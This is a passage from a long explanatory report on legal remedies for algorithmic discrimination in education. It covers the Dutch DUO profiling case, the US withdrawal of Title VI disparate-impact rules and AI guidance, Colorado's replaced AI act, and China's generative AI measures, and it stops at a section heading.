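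Bruins acknowledged that some people who had deliberately cheated would also get their money back. He considered this undesirable but unavoidable, since the home visits were the only evidence and DUO could no longer establish who had lived where years earlier. Repaying only students with a migration background would have been cheaper, but the flawed selection had led to visits to other students too.

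The Dutch data protection authority published its own findings on the same day, 11 November 2024. According to the trade publication Computable, it concluded that the algorithm was discriminatory and that DUO had therefore processed students' data unlawfully. DataGuidance's *Netherlands* specifies that this breached the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. The regulation thus provided a second way to reach a finding of discrimination without any student having to prove it.

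### Why only one case could be proved

Pocornie had her own experience and general research about face detection, whereas the researchers in the DUO case had totals for a quarter of a million people, sorted by origin and stage. The students DUO accused, like Pocornie, had no such data. For years they had contested DUO's decisions one at a time, and in the years Algorithm Audit examined, 79% to 85% of those who objected had a non-European background. DUO upheld their objections as often as anyone else's. But each objection concerned whether one student lived at one address, so the objection procedure could treat everyone equally without revealing that DUO was visiting the wrong people.

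It also helped that the three criteria in DUO's algorithm became public, because anyone could then ask which groups they affected most. European privacy law gives people some right to learn the main factors behind a fully automated decision and how much each one counts. A similar explanation of a face detector would do little to help a student like Pocornie, because the detector works from the pixels of an image and has no separate input for skin colour. She would need to know how often it failed for other people.

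National statistics could not easily have filled that gap, because the statistics office records country of birth, which is an unreliable guide to skin colour. A single university's exams may also include too few dark-skinned students for a firm conclusion.

Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tested a way to look for bias without data on ethnicity. Their tool repeatedly divides students into clusters to find clusters that were labelled high-risk unusually often or rarely, then checks on separate data whether the difference could be due to chance. In DUO's records, it found a cluster of students who were more often in vocational education and living near their parents. This matches the group that the national statistics had shown to be at a disadvantage.

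The result is less impressive than it sounds, because DUO's rules gave extra points for those characteristics. The tool should be more useful for systems whose rules nobody can read. Even then, someone has to recognise that a cluster corresponds to a protected group, which in the DUO case required national statistics. Several of the researchers work for Algorithm Audit, which developed the tool, and they present it as a starting point for human experts. In Pocornie's case, the tool might have found a cluster of students with old webcams, but it could have connected the failures to skin colour only if other data in the records correlated with it.

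DUO may use risk profiles again. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) argues that the old system discriminated by race and socio-economic status, and devotes a section to these plans. Bruins told parliament that risk-based checks seemed necessary, and promised that DUO would test any new criteria for correlation with migration background before choosing them. An independent expert body would examine the algorithm, and DUO would check periodically that it remained lawful. Outside researchers had needed about six months to establish indirect discrimination in this one process, and Bruins estimated that examining all of DUO's processes as thoroughly would take several years.

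## United States civil-rights law from the 2024 AI guidance to its withdrawal

In the Netherlands, Robin Pocornie supported her discrimination claim with general research on face detection, and her university then had to rebut a presumption of discrimination. Such research would help an American student much less, because a student who sues a school over race or national origin must prove that the school intended to discriminate. Congress has passed no law specifically on discrimination by education software, so students depend on general civil-rights laws from 1964 to 1990. In November 2024 the federal government published guidance on how those laws apply to AI in schools. By December 2026 it had withdrawn the guidance and repealed the Education Department's rules against unintentional racial discrimination.

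### The laws and the complaint procedure

| Law | Forbids discrimination by | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 | Race, colour or national origin | Schools and colleges that receive federal money |
| Title IX of the Education Amendments of 1972 | Sex | Schools and colleges that receive federal money |
| Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 | Disability | Schools and colleges that receive federal money |
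| Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 | Disability | State and local governments, including public schools, with or without federal money |

Nearly all public schools and most colleges receive federal money, so they must follow the civil-rights laws attached to it. These laws generally bind the school that uses an AI system, not the company that sold it, so a student harmed by a vendor's model has to complain about the school.

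Anyone can complain to the Education Department's Office for Civil Rights (OCR), for themselves or someone else, normally within 180 days of the alleged discrimination. OCR first checks only whether the alleged conduct, if it happened, could violate a law it enforces. If so, it can investigate at no cost to the student and obtain records the student would never see, such as an AI detector's results for a whole class. When OCR finds a violation, the school usually signs an agreement to change its practices. If the school refuses, the government can move to cut off its federal funding or take it to court. The 180-day limit is manageable for a student facing a misconduct hearing, but harder to meet for one who has no reason to suspect that the comments on their essay were biased.

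### Why disparate impact depended on agency rules

Title VI forbids discrimination "on the ground of race, color, or national origin" but does not define discrimination. The first regulations under the law, from 1964, also covered practices with a discriminatory effect. They let the government act against a school whose neutral policy harmed one group more than others, even if nobody had intended that.

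Students later lost the ability to enforce those regulations themselves. Alabama offered its driving test only in English, and Martha Sandoval sued because this put people born abroad at a disadvantage. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI. The Court considered it "beyond dispute" that the statute covers only intentional discrimination (Walsh and Sawchuk, 2026, *Education Department Scraps Longstanding Discrimination Rules*). It assumed, without deciding, that agencies could still make rules against disparate impact. From then on, a student with a disparate-impact claim under Title VI needed a federal agency that had such a rule and was willing to enforce it.

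According to EducationCounsel (2026), an American education-policy consultancy, a school's neutral practice broke the rules if it caused a significant disparity between groups and either served no legitimate purpose or had an equally good alternative that would cause less disparity. The hypothetical detector wrongly flags 10% of second-language students' honest essays and 1% of everyone else's. If language closely tracked national origin at a school that used it, this gap would probably count as a significant disparity. Catching cheats is a legitimate purpose, so the case would depend on whether another method, such as reviewing drafts, would catch as many cheats with fewer false accusations. An audit of the detector's error rates would be central evidence in such a case, but weak evidence of the school's intent.

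### The guidance of November 2024

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, gave the Education Department a year to produce resources on the safe, responsible and non-discriminatory use of AI in education. In July 2024 the department published *Designing for Education with Artificial Intelligence*, a non-binding guide that urged software developers to protect civil rights, advance equity and provide evidence that their products work.

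In November, the U.S. Department of Education's Office for Civil Rights (OCR) followed with guidance for schools, *Avoiding the Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Its broad definition of AI covers simple models that predict dropout as well as chatbots. Its 21 hypothetical examples involve race and national origin, sex, disability, and combinations of these. In one, exam software flags a student's eye movements as suspicious when they come from a vision impairment. In another, a college scores engineering applicants with software that uses past admissions data, and nearly 90% of its past students are men. Men and women apply in about equal numbers, but about 80% of those admitted are men.

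For each example, OCR concluded that it would have, or would likely have, reason to open an investigation, which is well short of finding that the school broke the law. The guidance created no new legal duties, but it made clear that schools could not simply blame the software. In one example, a program recommends more separate teaching for Black students with disabilities than for White students with similar needs. The principal answers that the software is just doing its job, but OCR would still have reason to investigate.

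### How OCR analysed three of the examples

To judge claims of different treatment, OCR often used a three-step test:

1. Did the school treat a student differently from a similarly situated student of another race, colour or national origin? If not, the claim fails under this test.
2. Can the school give a legitimate, non-discriminatory reason? If not, OCR could find discrimination.
3. Is that the school's true reason, or a pretext? If it is a pretext, OCR could find discrimination.

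The test is easiest to apply to Example 6. A high school buys software that predicts who will drop out, using attendance, discipline records, whether the student has a two-parent household, and whether the student belongs to a racial or ethnic minority. The software puts red flags beside students' names on class lists. The assistant principal then excludes the flagged students from college visits because he thinks they are unlikely to go to college.

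Two students who are alike in every other input can get different results because of their race, so the answer to the first question is yes. The school would reply that it considered only students' chances of attending college, but its estimate of those chances depends partly on race. That makes the reason itself discriminatory, so OCR would have little need for the third step.

In Example 5, a harder case, a school uses a risk score to help decide how severely to punish students. The software was trained on years of records in which the school disciplined Black students more often and more harshly than similar students of other races. Race is not an input, but Black students tend to get high scores and White students low ones. When parents complain, the principal tells them that a machine that is not given a student's race is less biased than a school official.

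Here the first step depends on what makes two students similar. Suppose a Black student and a White student start the same fight, and the Black student has three earlier offences on file while the White student has one. Their files put them in different situations, but they may have behaved identically if staff recorded behaviour in one that they ignored in the other. OCR's example treats such students as similar by stating that the records reflect discrimination. The principal can still give a neutral reason at the second step and seems to believe it, which makes pretext difficult to prove at the third. The school could therefore pass the test unless OCR treated the original disciplinary decisions as the violation.

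OCR presented both examples as possible different treatment rather than disparate impact, although the discipline score is close to a standard example of disparate impact. It may have done so because the statute itself bans different treatment, and a later administration cannot repeal a statute by changing a regulation.

In Example 1, a teacher runs a whole class's book reports through a free AI-writing detector that makes many more errors on non-native speakers' essays. It flags only the work of the two English learners, who had not used AI. The teacher fails them both, and when one student's parent appeals, the principal trusts the detector over the student. The three-step test does not help these students much, because the teacher checked everyone's reports the same way.

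OCR relied instead on a separate duty. It read Title VI as requiring schools to help English learners take part "equally and meaningfully" in ordinary lessons, which a student who fails because of a faulty detector may be unable to do. This duty applies only to elementary and secondary schools, but the lawsuits over detectors described earlier were against universities.

### How the Trump administration reversed the policy

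President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. On 23 April he signed an order promoting AI in education and Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", according to McGuireWoods' *DOJ Promulgates Final Rule Removing Disparate Impact Regulations Under Title VI* (2025).

The order promoting AI led to a letter on 22 July 2025 about how schools and colleges may spend federal grants on AI. Campus Technology's *ED Issues Guidance on the Use of Federal Grant Funds* (2025) lists the three main uses as teaching materials, tutoring, and advice on college and careers. Colleges already use predictive models in advising, so the letter encouraged spending in an area where researchers have measured racial gaps in errors. In the U.S. Department of Education's announcement, Secretary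 Linda McMahon stressed the role of parents and teachers in guiding the ethical use of AI. She also proposed favouring AI projects in future grant competitions.

The administration removed the disparate-impact rules one agency at a time. The Department of Justice (2025) repealed its Title VI provisions in December 2025, without the usual period for public comment. The Education Department repealed its own in *Rescinding Portions of the Department of Education Title VI Regulations* (2026), which took effect on 24 July 2026, the day it was published. The department also promised not to pursue schools over unintentional disparate impact, according to the New Jersey School Boards Association's *U.S. Department of Education Rescinds Title VI Regulations*. It left in place schools' duty to deal with racial harassment.

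The department has also withdrawn much of its guidance on civil rights. In August 2025 it withdrew a 2015 letter on schools' duties to English learners without announcing it (Najarro (2025), in *Trump Admin. Quietly Rescinds Guidance on English Learners' Rights*). In October 2026 the Education and Justice departments declared seven more civil-rights documents unenforceable, including protections for English learners (Modan (2026), in *Trump administration*). News reports differ on whether the departments had withdrawn these seven or were still reviewing them.

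On 3 December 2026 the Education Department announced that it was withdrawing 118 guidance documents, and it published the notice in the Federal Register the next day. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026), the documents include guidance on disparate impact and on race in school admissions. Knott's *ED Rescinds 'Outdated' Guidance Docs* (2026) reports that McMahon wrote to schools that the department would no longer rely on any of them as statements of its interpretation or enforcement position.

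*Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools* (Klein, 2026) reports that one of the 118 was a Biden-era document on AI bias. This was probably OCR's guidance with the 21 examples. But the department's online copy had been stamped "formally rescinded" since at least April 2026. The December notice may therefore have recorded a withdrawal made months earlier without an announcement, much as the English-learner letter had disappeared. The notice may also refer to another document, such as the guide for developers. The exact date makes little legal difference, because neither document was binding.

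### The argument over disparate impact

The administration first argues that if Title VI forbids only intentional discrimination, an agency has no authority to forbid more. The passage in *Sandoval* about what the statute covers supports this argument. But the Court did not strike down the agencies' rules in that case, and they remained in force for another 25 years.

The U.S. Department of Education's second argument is that the old rules cause discrimination. In its press release on the July rule, the department contends that schools could be found in violation of the old rules based on "demographic data alone", and so had to engage in "racial balancing" to comply. Department spokesperson Sabin Sidney told the Associated Press that earlier administrations had coerced schools into disciplining students differently by race, and that this had made classrooms unsafe (Ma (2026), in *Trump administration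 moves to limit fixes for systemic racism in schools*).

EducationCounsel calls the first part of this a mischaracterisation, since a disparity alone did not prove a violation. Catherine Lhamon, who led OCR under Presidents Obama and Biden, told Walsh and Sawchuk that the Obama-era office had found no unjustified impact in some discipline cases. The critics are right about what the rules required, but a rule can encourage racial balancing without requiring it. A principal who fears that a large gap will bring investigators can reduce it by punishing fewer students of one race, regardless of the students' conduct. The press release gives no figures on how often this happened.

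About 60 civil-rights and education groups condemned the July rule. Lhamon's main objection is that intentional discrimination is harder to prove, so some harm will go unremedied. This objection is particularly strong for software, because a model trained on prejudiced records can reproduce the prejudice even if neither the provider nor the school intends it. Under a legal test based only on intent, that is not a violation.

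Ray Li of the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil-rights organisation, argues that the old rules also influenced school districts without being enforced. Li, a former OCR lawyer, says most districts wrote their policies with disparate impact in mind because a future administration might enforce the rules. If so, the repeal could affect what districts buy and how they test it, even where OCR would never have investigated.

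The groups also object that the department skipped public comment by using an exemption for matters such as grants and contracts. If a court rejects that use, it could strike down the repeal without deciding what Title VI means. The department could then start again with a comment period.

A later administration could try to restore the rules. An August 2026 letter, in which the department insists that future administrations must reject disparate-impact liability, would not bind it. But a restored rule would be harder to defend in court than the old one was, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws.

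### The three examples under today's law

The family in Example 6 could still file a complaint or sue for intentional discrimination, because the software uses race directly. After the Supreme Court largely ended race-conscious college admissions in 2023, a school would have great difficulty justifying the use of race to keep students away from college visits. But the family would first have to learn that race was an input. Students in Wisconsin learned of their state's dropout system only when a reporter called.

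The vendor could remove most of the legal risk by deleting race from the inputs, but Yu and colleagues' results suggest that this might hardly change the gaps between groups. Parents would then have little recourse except a disparate-impact claim, which the department no longer accepts.

Proxies can still be illegal if someone chooses them because of race. In July 2026 the Justice Department decided that a California medical school had broken Title VI by considering applicants' hardship, such as low parental income. It called this a "racial proxy" meant to increase diversity, according to EducationCounsel. By the same reasoning, a vendor that chose postcode to flag Black students would be using race intentionally, but one that chose it to improve predictions would probably be safe, even if the results were the same.

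The administration's position also threatens attempts to use race to help students. In one of the Virginia models that Bird and colleagues built, adding race would have put more Black students on the list for tutoring and reduced a bias against them. A White student just below the new cut-off could now complain of different treatment. A college that wants to correct the same bias would take less legal risk by collecting better information about all its first-term students.

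In Example 5, much of the parents' claim is now doubtful. The department's August 2026 letter on school discipline advises that a school does not discriminate by race if it evenly enforces a neutral policy with mandatory punishments and did not adopt the policy because of race (Walsh (2026), in *Education Department Tells Schools Race Can't Factor Into Student Discipline*). The school would rely on this advice because the software does not use race. The advice does not fit the case perfectly, because a risk score can lead to different punishments for two students who commit the same offence, which a mandatory punishment would not allow.

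The parents can still challenge the decisions behind the data. If staff suspended Black students for behaviour they excused in White students, that is different treatment under any reading of Title VI. But the parents would need comparable incidents and some evidence that race was the reason. It would not be enough to show that the software gives Black students higher scores. It would also not be enough to show that the principal knew about the pattern and kept the software, because the Supreme Court held in 1979 that intent means acting "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it.

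In its letter, the department treats a school as discriminating by race if it evaluates the racial outcomes of discipline policies and makes decisions because of them. On that reading, a school could not fix the software by adjusting its scores to narrow the gap between Black and White students. It could stop using the software for a reason unrelated to race, for instance because the scores predict behaviour poorly or because students should get the same punishment for the same offence.

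The letter does not have the force of law, and it does not clearly forbid a school from measuring errors by race if the school changes nothing as a result. Still, a cautious school lawyer may well advise against collecting figures that the school cannot safely act on. The problem would then go undetected, as it would at the hypothetical college that deleted its ethnicity column.

The two students in Example 1 are in a weaker position than they were in 2024. They could show different treatment if the teacher had checked only English learners' work, or had let native speakers explain a flag but refused to hear the two students. The teacher did neither on the facts OCR gave.

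The duty to help English learners is also less secure. It goes back to *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), in which the Supreme Court applied the federal rules on discriminatory effects to Chinese-speaking students in San Francisco. The Court later abandoned that decision's broad reading of Title VI, and the Education Department has now repealed its rules on effects. But the Equal Educational Opportunities Act of 1974 requires public schools to take "appropriate action" to overcome language barriers, and students can sue under it. The Act may give the two students their best remaining claim, although courts have mostly used it to judge language programmes, not individual grades. It does not help university students, who would have to prove intentional discrimination under Title VI.

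Disabled students kept more protection because the July rule changed only the Title VI regulations. Section 504 requires colleges to make the academic adjustments needed to avoid discriminating against disabled students. The student whose vision impairment triggers the exam software can therefore ask for another form of supervision without having to show how often the software fails for other people. Pocornie had no comparable right to an adjustment for her skin colour, and a Black student in the United States would not have one either.

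### Who would investigate a complaint

OCR needs staff to investigate even strong complaints. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found in *Department of Education* (2026) that the Education Department sent layoff notices to 299 of OCR's 575 staff in March 2025 and closed seven of the office's 12 regional branches. The department paid up to $38 million in salaries and benefits to OCR staff who did no work between March and December.

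From March to September 2025, OCR received more than 9,000 complaints and resolved 7,072, 90% of them by dismissal, according to K-12 Dive, an education news site. A dismissal can be correct, as when a complaint arrives too late or concerns a matter outside OCR's authority. But a case about software takes more work than most, because investigators would have to get the software's inputs from the vendor and compare similar students. One family's complaint rarely contains that information.

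In June 2026 the Education Department handed most of OCR's daily work to the Justice Department, keeping only some tasks, such as final determinations in civil-rights cases (ABC News' *Trump ramps up Education Department's dismantling with changes on special education* (2026)). Marcus (2026) supports the move in *Why Moving the Office of Civil Rights from ED to DOJ*, arguing that civil-rights enforcement is a form of law enforcement. The Justice Department has more experience taking schools to court, but Ma reports that it has also closed more than 50 school desegregation cases since President Trump took office. Former federal civil-rights lawyers told K-12 Dive that they expect the government to close or narrow its remaining disparate-impact investigations of schools.

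## Colorado's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and its repeal

Colorado passed a law that went much further than the federal guidance on AI in schools, which appeared six months later. The law required companies that build AI systems and organisations that use them to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, intentional or not. The legal blog Byte Back (2026) calls this the first comprehensive state AI law to impose such a duty. The duty never took effect. The legislature postponed it, a federal court suspended its enforcement, and in May 2026 Colorado replaced it with a law that mainly requires disclosure.

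### What the 2024 act required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of a protected characteristic. These characteristics included race, sex, disability, national origin and limited proficiency in English. If an AI-writing detector misjudged the essay of a student with limited English, the student would therefore not have had to argue that language was a proxy for national origin. But the act did not specify which differences in impact were unlawful. If "unlawful" meant unlawful under other discrimination laws, the act added a duty to prevent discrimination without forbidding anything new.

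The duty applied to systems that made a "consequential decision" or were a substantial factor in one. Such a decision significantly affected whether a Colorado resident got, for example, a job, a loan, housing or "education enrollment or an education opportunity". To be a substantial factor, a system's output only had to assist the decision and be capable of changing it, so a system was not exempt just because a person made the final decision.

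Suppose a Colorado university buys software that scores each applicant from 0 to 100 on their predicted chance of graduating, and staff use the score to rank applications. Under the 2024 act, the vendor would have had to document how it had tested the score for discrimination and what it had done to reduce any it found. The university would have needed a risk-management programme modelled on a recognised standard, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's. It would also have had to complete an impact assessment describing the score's purpose, inputs and outputs, any foreseeable risk of discrimination, and the steps the university was taking to reduce that risk.

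The university would have had to repeat the assessment every year and after any substantial change to the software. It would also have had to check annually whether the score was causing discrimination, and report any it found to the state attorney general within 90 days. If it met all these requirements, it would have been presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could have tried to rebut this. Applicants could not have sued under the act.

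The act did not specify which figures the university had to compare. An impact assessment had to include "any metrics" the university used to evaluate the score, but those could have been overall accuracy figures with no breakdown by group. The annual check would have been hard to do honestly without comparing groups, but the university could have chosen the comparison. Since different measures of fairness seldom all give the same result, it could often have found one on which the score looked acceptable. The attorney general had the power to settle this through rules, but never made any under the 2024 act.

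### Why the act never took effect

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 with reservations and urged the legislature to "significantly improve" it before it took effect on 1 February 2026, according to the National Law Review. Businesses objected that the risk-management and impact-assessment duties were too broad, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the start to 30 June 2026. A working group that Polis set up then proposed replacing those duties with disclosure, human review and record-keeping (Boudjalis, in *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act*).

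The federal government also opposed the act. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order gave Colorado's act as an example of a law that might force AI models to produce false results. It also set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*.

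In the first case, xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on 9 April 2026. The company argued that the act violated free speech by making developers change their models' output to fit the state's views, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). It also argued that the act was unconstitutionally vague, burdened interstate commerce and denied equal protection. The Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April, its first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the December order.

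The Justice Department relied on equal protection, arguing that the act forced companies to discriminate by requiring them to prevent even unintentional disparate impact. Some remedies do treat people differently by group, such as raising a cut-off for one group alone, but others do not. For example, the Dutch student-finance agency could have dropped the criteria that predicted misuse poorly and applied the same rule to every student. The act also required only reasonable care, a lower standard than equal results.

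The department had a stronger objection to the act's exemption for systems used solely to widen a pool of applicants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". After the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on college admissions, an exemption for race-conscious recruitment was open to challenge, although widening a pool of applicants is different from choosing whom to admit.

No court has ruled on these arguments. Weiser and xAI agreed to pause the case while the legislature rewrote the act. The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) of 27 April granted their joint motion, so it does not indicate how the court would have decided. The order protected companies from investigation or penalties for anything they did up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law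 Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung wrote that the pause "does not negatively impact nonparties" (MLex's *Colorado AG's agreement to pause enforcement of state AI law* (2026)). That is doubtful, because Colorado residents would otherwise have gained the act's protections on 30 June.

### What replaced it

Polis signed the new act on 14 May 2026. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that it had broad bipartisan support. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 and drops the term "algorithmic discrimination". It regulates "automated decision-making technology", meaning software that uses personal data to produce a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output for a decision about someone. The main duties apply when this output "materially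 influences" a consequential decision, meaning the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. For example, a score that staff use to rank applicants meets this test.

The table compares the two acts' requirements for the university's admissions score.

| | 2024 act, never in force | 2026 act, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by vendor and university | No new duty; existing discrimination law applies |
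| Testing | Yearly impact assessment and yearly check for discrimination | None |
| Information from the vendor | Includes how it tested for discrimination | Includes known risks and limitations |
| Notice before the decision | Direct notice to each applicant where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Notice after a rejection | Main reasons, the score's role, and the data used | The score's role, within 30 days; details of the software and data on request |
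| Correction | Incorrect personal data | Incorrect personal data, but not scores or predictions |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
| If the university finds discrimination | Report to the attorney general within 90 days | No duty to report |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

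The vendor's duty to disclose known risks is limited, because a vendor that has never compared its system's results across groups has no known gap to disclose. The 2024 act also covered "reasonably foreseeable" risks.

An applicant can have a wrong maths grade corrected under the new act. If the grade is right but the prediction is unfair, the only remedy is human review. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision, look at the primary evidence, and not simply defer to the score.

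In some respects the new act is stronger. The 2024 act protected only Colorado residents, whereas the new one also covers people from other states who apply to a Colorado university. It confirms that both the university and its vendor can be liable under the state's existing discrimination laws, and requires courts to divide the fault between them. It also voids contract terms that make one party pay for the other's discrimination.

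Much education software probably falls outside the new act, which excludes "classroom personalization" and routine student support unless they materially influence a consequential decision. The act would rarely cover AI-written comments on an essay or a dropout alert that leads only to a call from an adviser. If an alert system misses a struggling student, nobody has denied the student anything, so the duty to send a notice does not arise. The act could cover an AI-writing detector if its result led to an expulsion, although a university might argue that the detector falls under the act's exclusion for fraud-prevention technology.

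### Whether the act covers public schools and universities

Both acts apply to a "person doing business" in Colorado, and neither states outright whether that includes public schools and universities. The new act applies to nonprofits and has no exemption for small organisations (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026), so it should cover private universities.

The act probably covers public schools and colleges too. It has special provisions for institutions subject to FERPA, the federal law on student records, which covers nearly all public schools and colleges. Holland & Knight (2026) describes such provisions as absent or underdeveloped in the 2024 act. One of the provisions refers to a "district complaint or appeal process", which would make little sense if the act excluded school districts. Colorado's privacy law also exempts data held by state universities, and the act sets that exemption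 aside for the right to correct data. The evidence against coverage is that the act is a consumer-protection law and uses phrases such as "commercially reasonable", which fit a bank better than a public university. A public university would be wise to assume that the act applies, but the attorney general or a court would have to settle the question.

The FERPA provisions let an institution use its existing student-records procedures to send notices, correct data and reconsider decisions. But FERPA gives rights only to people who have attended the institution, and rejected applicants have not. For admissions decisions, a university would therefore have to open those procedures to applicants or set up new ones.

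### The rules and the lawsuit in late 2026

Much of what a rejected applicant learns will depend on the attorney general's rules, which are due by 1 January 2027. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would require a university to give the principal reasons for a rejection and to disclose any score that contributed to it. In one example, a private high school rejects an applicant partly because of inferences drawn from social media, and must tell the applicant so. An institution that could not explain how the software influenced its decision would break the law, which would be a serious problem for colleges that see only a vendor's scores.

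The department revised the draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October, where business groups objected to the short time they had to comply (Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*). On behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months and argued that parts of the draft went beyond the statute (*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The department had promised only to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

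Enforcement may be modest in any case. The Colorado General Assembly gave the department $46,190 to implement the act in the 2026–27 budget year, assuming the work would require an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

The lawsuit was still open in October, with enforcement suspended (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the case is on hold until the attorney general has made rules for the 2024 act or its successor and the court has decided on an injunction. The case could therefore resume just as the new act takes effect, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that it might delay the start. But xAI's main target was the duty to prevent discrimination, which has been repealed, so to block the new act xAI would need to attack the disclosure requirements.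 It has already challenged a California law on disclosing training data, but a trial court refused an injunction, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, and xAI has appealed.

Other states offer little more protection for now. California's rules on automated decisions also cover education, but they too start on 1 January 2027 and apply only to larger businesses and those that trade heavily in personal data. Since January 2026, Texas has banned AI systems intended to discriminate unlawfully, but under its law a disparate impact alone does not prove intent.

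### Whether disclosure is enough

One argument for Colorado's new approach is that discrimination was already illegal, and that people, like the students in Wisconsin, mainly lacked the information to challenge it. An applicant who receives a notice at least learns that a score exists and can point out a missing transcript or a wrong grade. If the notice gives the applicant's postcode as a reason, a lawyer can investigate it as a proxy. The 2024 act, by contrast, could have produced a lot of paperwork that applicants never saw, because it made the impact assessments the attorney general collected exempt from public-records requests.

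Vendors also have a reason to test their products if they can be liable for discrimination and cannot pass the cost on to the university. But this incentive works only if someone can bring a credible claim, and a gap between groups is very hard to see from individual notices.

Suppose that 4,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B would graduate if the university admitted them. Because of the score, the university rejects 10% of those in group A and 20% of those in group B. It sends 400 rejection letters to group A and 200 to group B, and each letter truthfully gives low grades or a lack of advanced courses as the reason. Someone who collected all 600 letters might conclude that group A was worse off. To see that group B was rejected at a higher rate, they would also need the number of applicants from each group, which the university knows and the applicants do not.

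Human review has the same limitation. A careful reviewer can correct one applicant's result but cannot tell from one file how the score treats a group. Only applicants who ask get a review, so reviews could widen the gap if group B's applicants ask less often. The objection procedure at the Dutch student-finance agency failed to expose biased selection for the same reason.

Existing law does not fully replace the repealed duty. Title VI now gives students little protection against unintentional discrimination. Colorado's own discrimination laws still apply, and a plaintiff could obtain the university's figures through a lawsuit. But the plaintiff would first need a reason to suspect a gap between groups, and the new act does not require anyone to look for one. A university may also prefer not to look, because its findings could be used as evidence against it. The 2024 act would have required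 it to check every year anyway.

The August draft of the rules would allow an institution to publish overall statistics, such as its software's five most common outputs and the share of people who received each. Requiring it to publish selection rates by group would do far more to expose a gap between groups. The university already has the scores and would need only data on applicants' groups, which many American universities collect voluntarily. The rates would show which gaps to investigate, though they would not prove discrimination, since the groups' records might differ. The university could then score earlier students whose results it knows and compare the errors across groups. Such a requirement would probably need new legislation, because the 2026 act does not clearly authorize the attorney general to demand comparisons between groups.

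## China's rule on algorithm design, training data and service provision

China has had a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination in force since 15 August 2023, whereas Colorado never enforced its similar duty. China's duty comes from Article 4(2) of the *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued with six other bodies, including the Ministry of Education. In 2025 China added a national standard that tests whether a model's answers contain discriminatory content, but an AI essay marker can pass this test and still give rural students lower marks than their work deserves.

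### What Article 4(2) requires

A single sentence in the official Chinese text of 国家网信办's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023) requires "effective measures" to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation, health "and so on". The duty applies during algorithm design, training data selection, model generation and optimisation, service provision, and similar processes.

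Article 4(2) covers most of the stages at which bias can enter a system. A company that builds an essay marker decides what the marker should reward, chooses a set of essays that teachers have already scored, adjusts the model until its marks agree with theirs, and then sells it to schools. The article applies to each of these steps, so a regulator could object to the choice of essays before the marker had scored any students. Article 7 adds that providers must take effective measures to make their training data more accurate, objective and diverse. Article 8 requires providers to set clear rules for the people who label the data, in this case the teachers who scored the essays, and to check samples of their work.

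The list of characteristics differs from those in most Western laws. It includes region, meaning the part of the country a person comes from, which is a familiar ground of prejudice in Chinese hiring. In 2019 a court in Hangzhou awarded 10,000 yuan to a woman whom a resort had refused to hire because she came from Henan province. Occupation could matter in education if a model predicted lower achievement for a factory worker's child, although the text does not specify whether a parent's occupation counts. Health might include disability, which the list does not name. Family income and rural household registration are also missing, but because the list ends with "and so on" (等), a regulator could add any of these.

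The Measures do not define "effective measures" or "discrimination". They leave open how large a gap between groups must be to count as discrimination, whether a provider may justify it, and whether it must be intentional. Unintended gaps probably count, since a duty to prevent discrimination when selecting training data would achieve little if it applied only to companies that intended to discriminate.

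"Effective" is harder to interpret. It could mean that a measure must work, in which case a provider whose automated marking system underrates rural students has broken the rule however hard it tried. It could also mean that the provider need only take adequate steps, in which case it can defend itself by showing that it followed the national standard. The second reading is much more favourable to companies, and it makes the content of the standard very important.

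### What changed from the April 2023 draft

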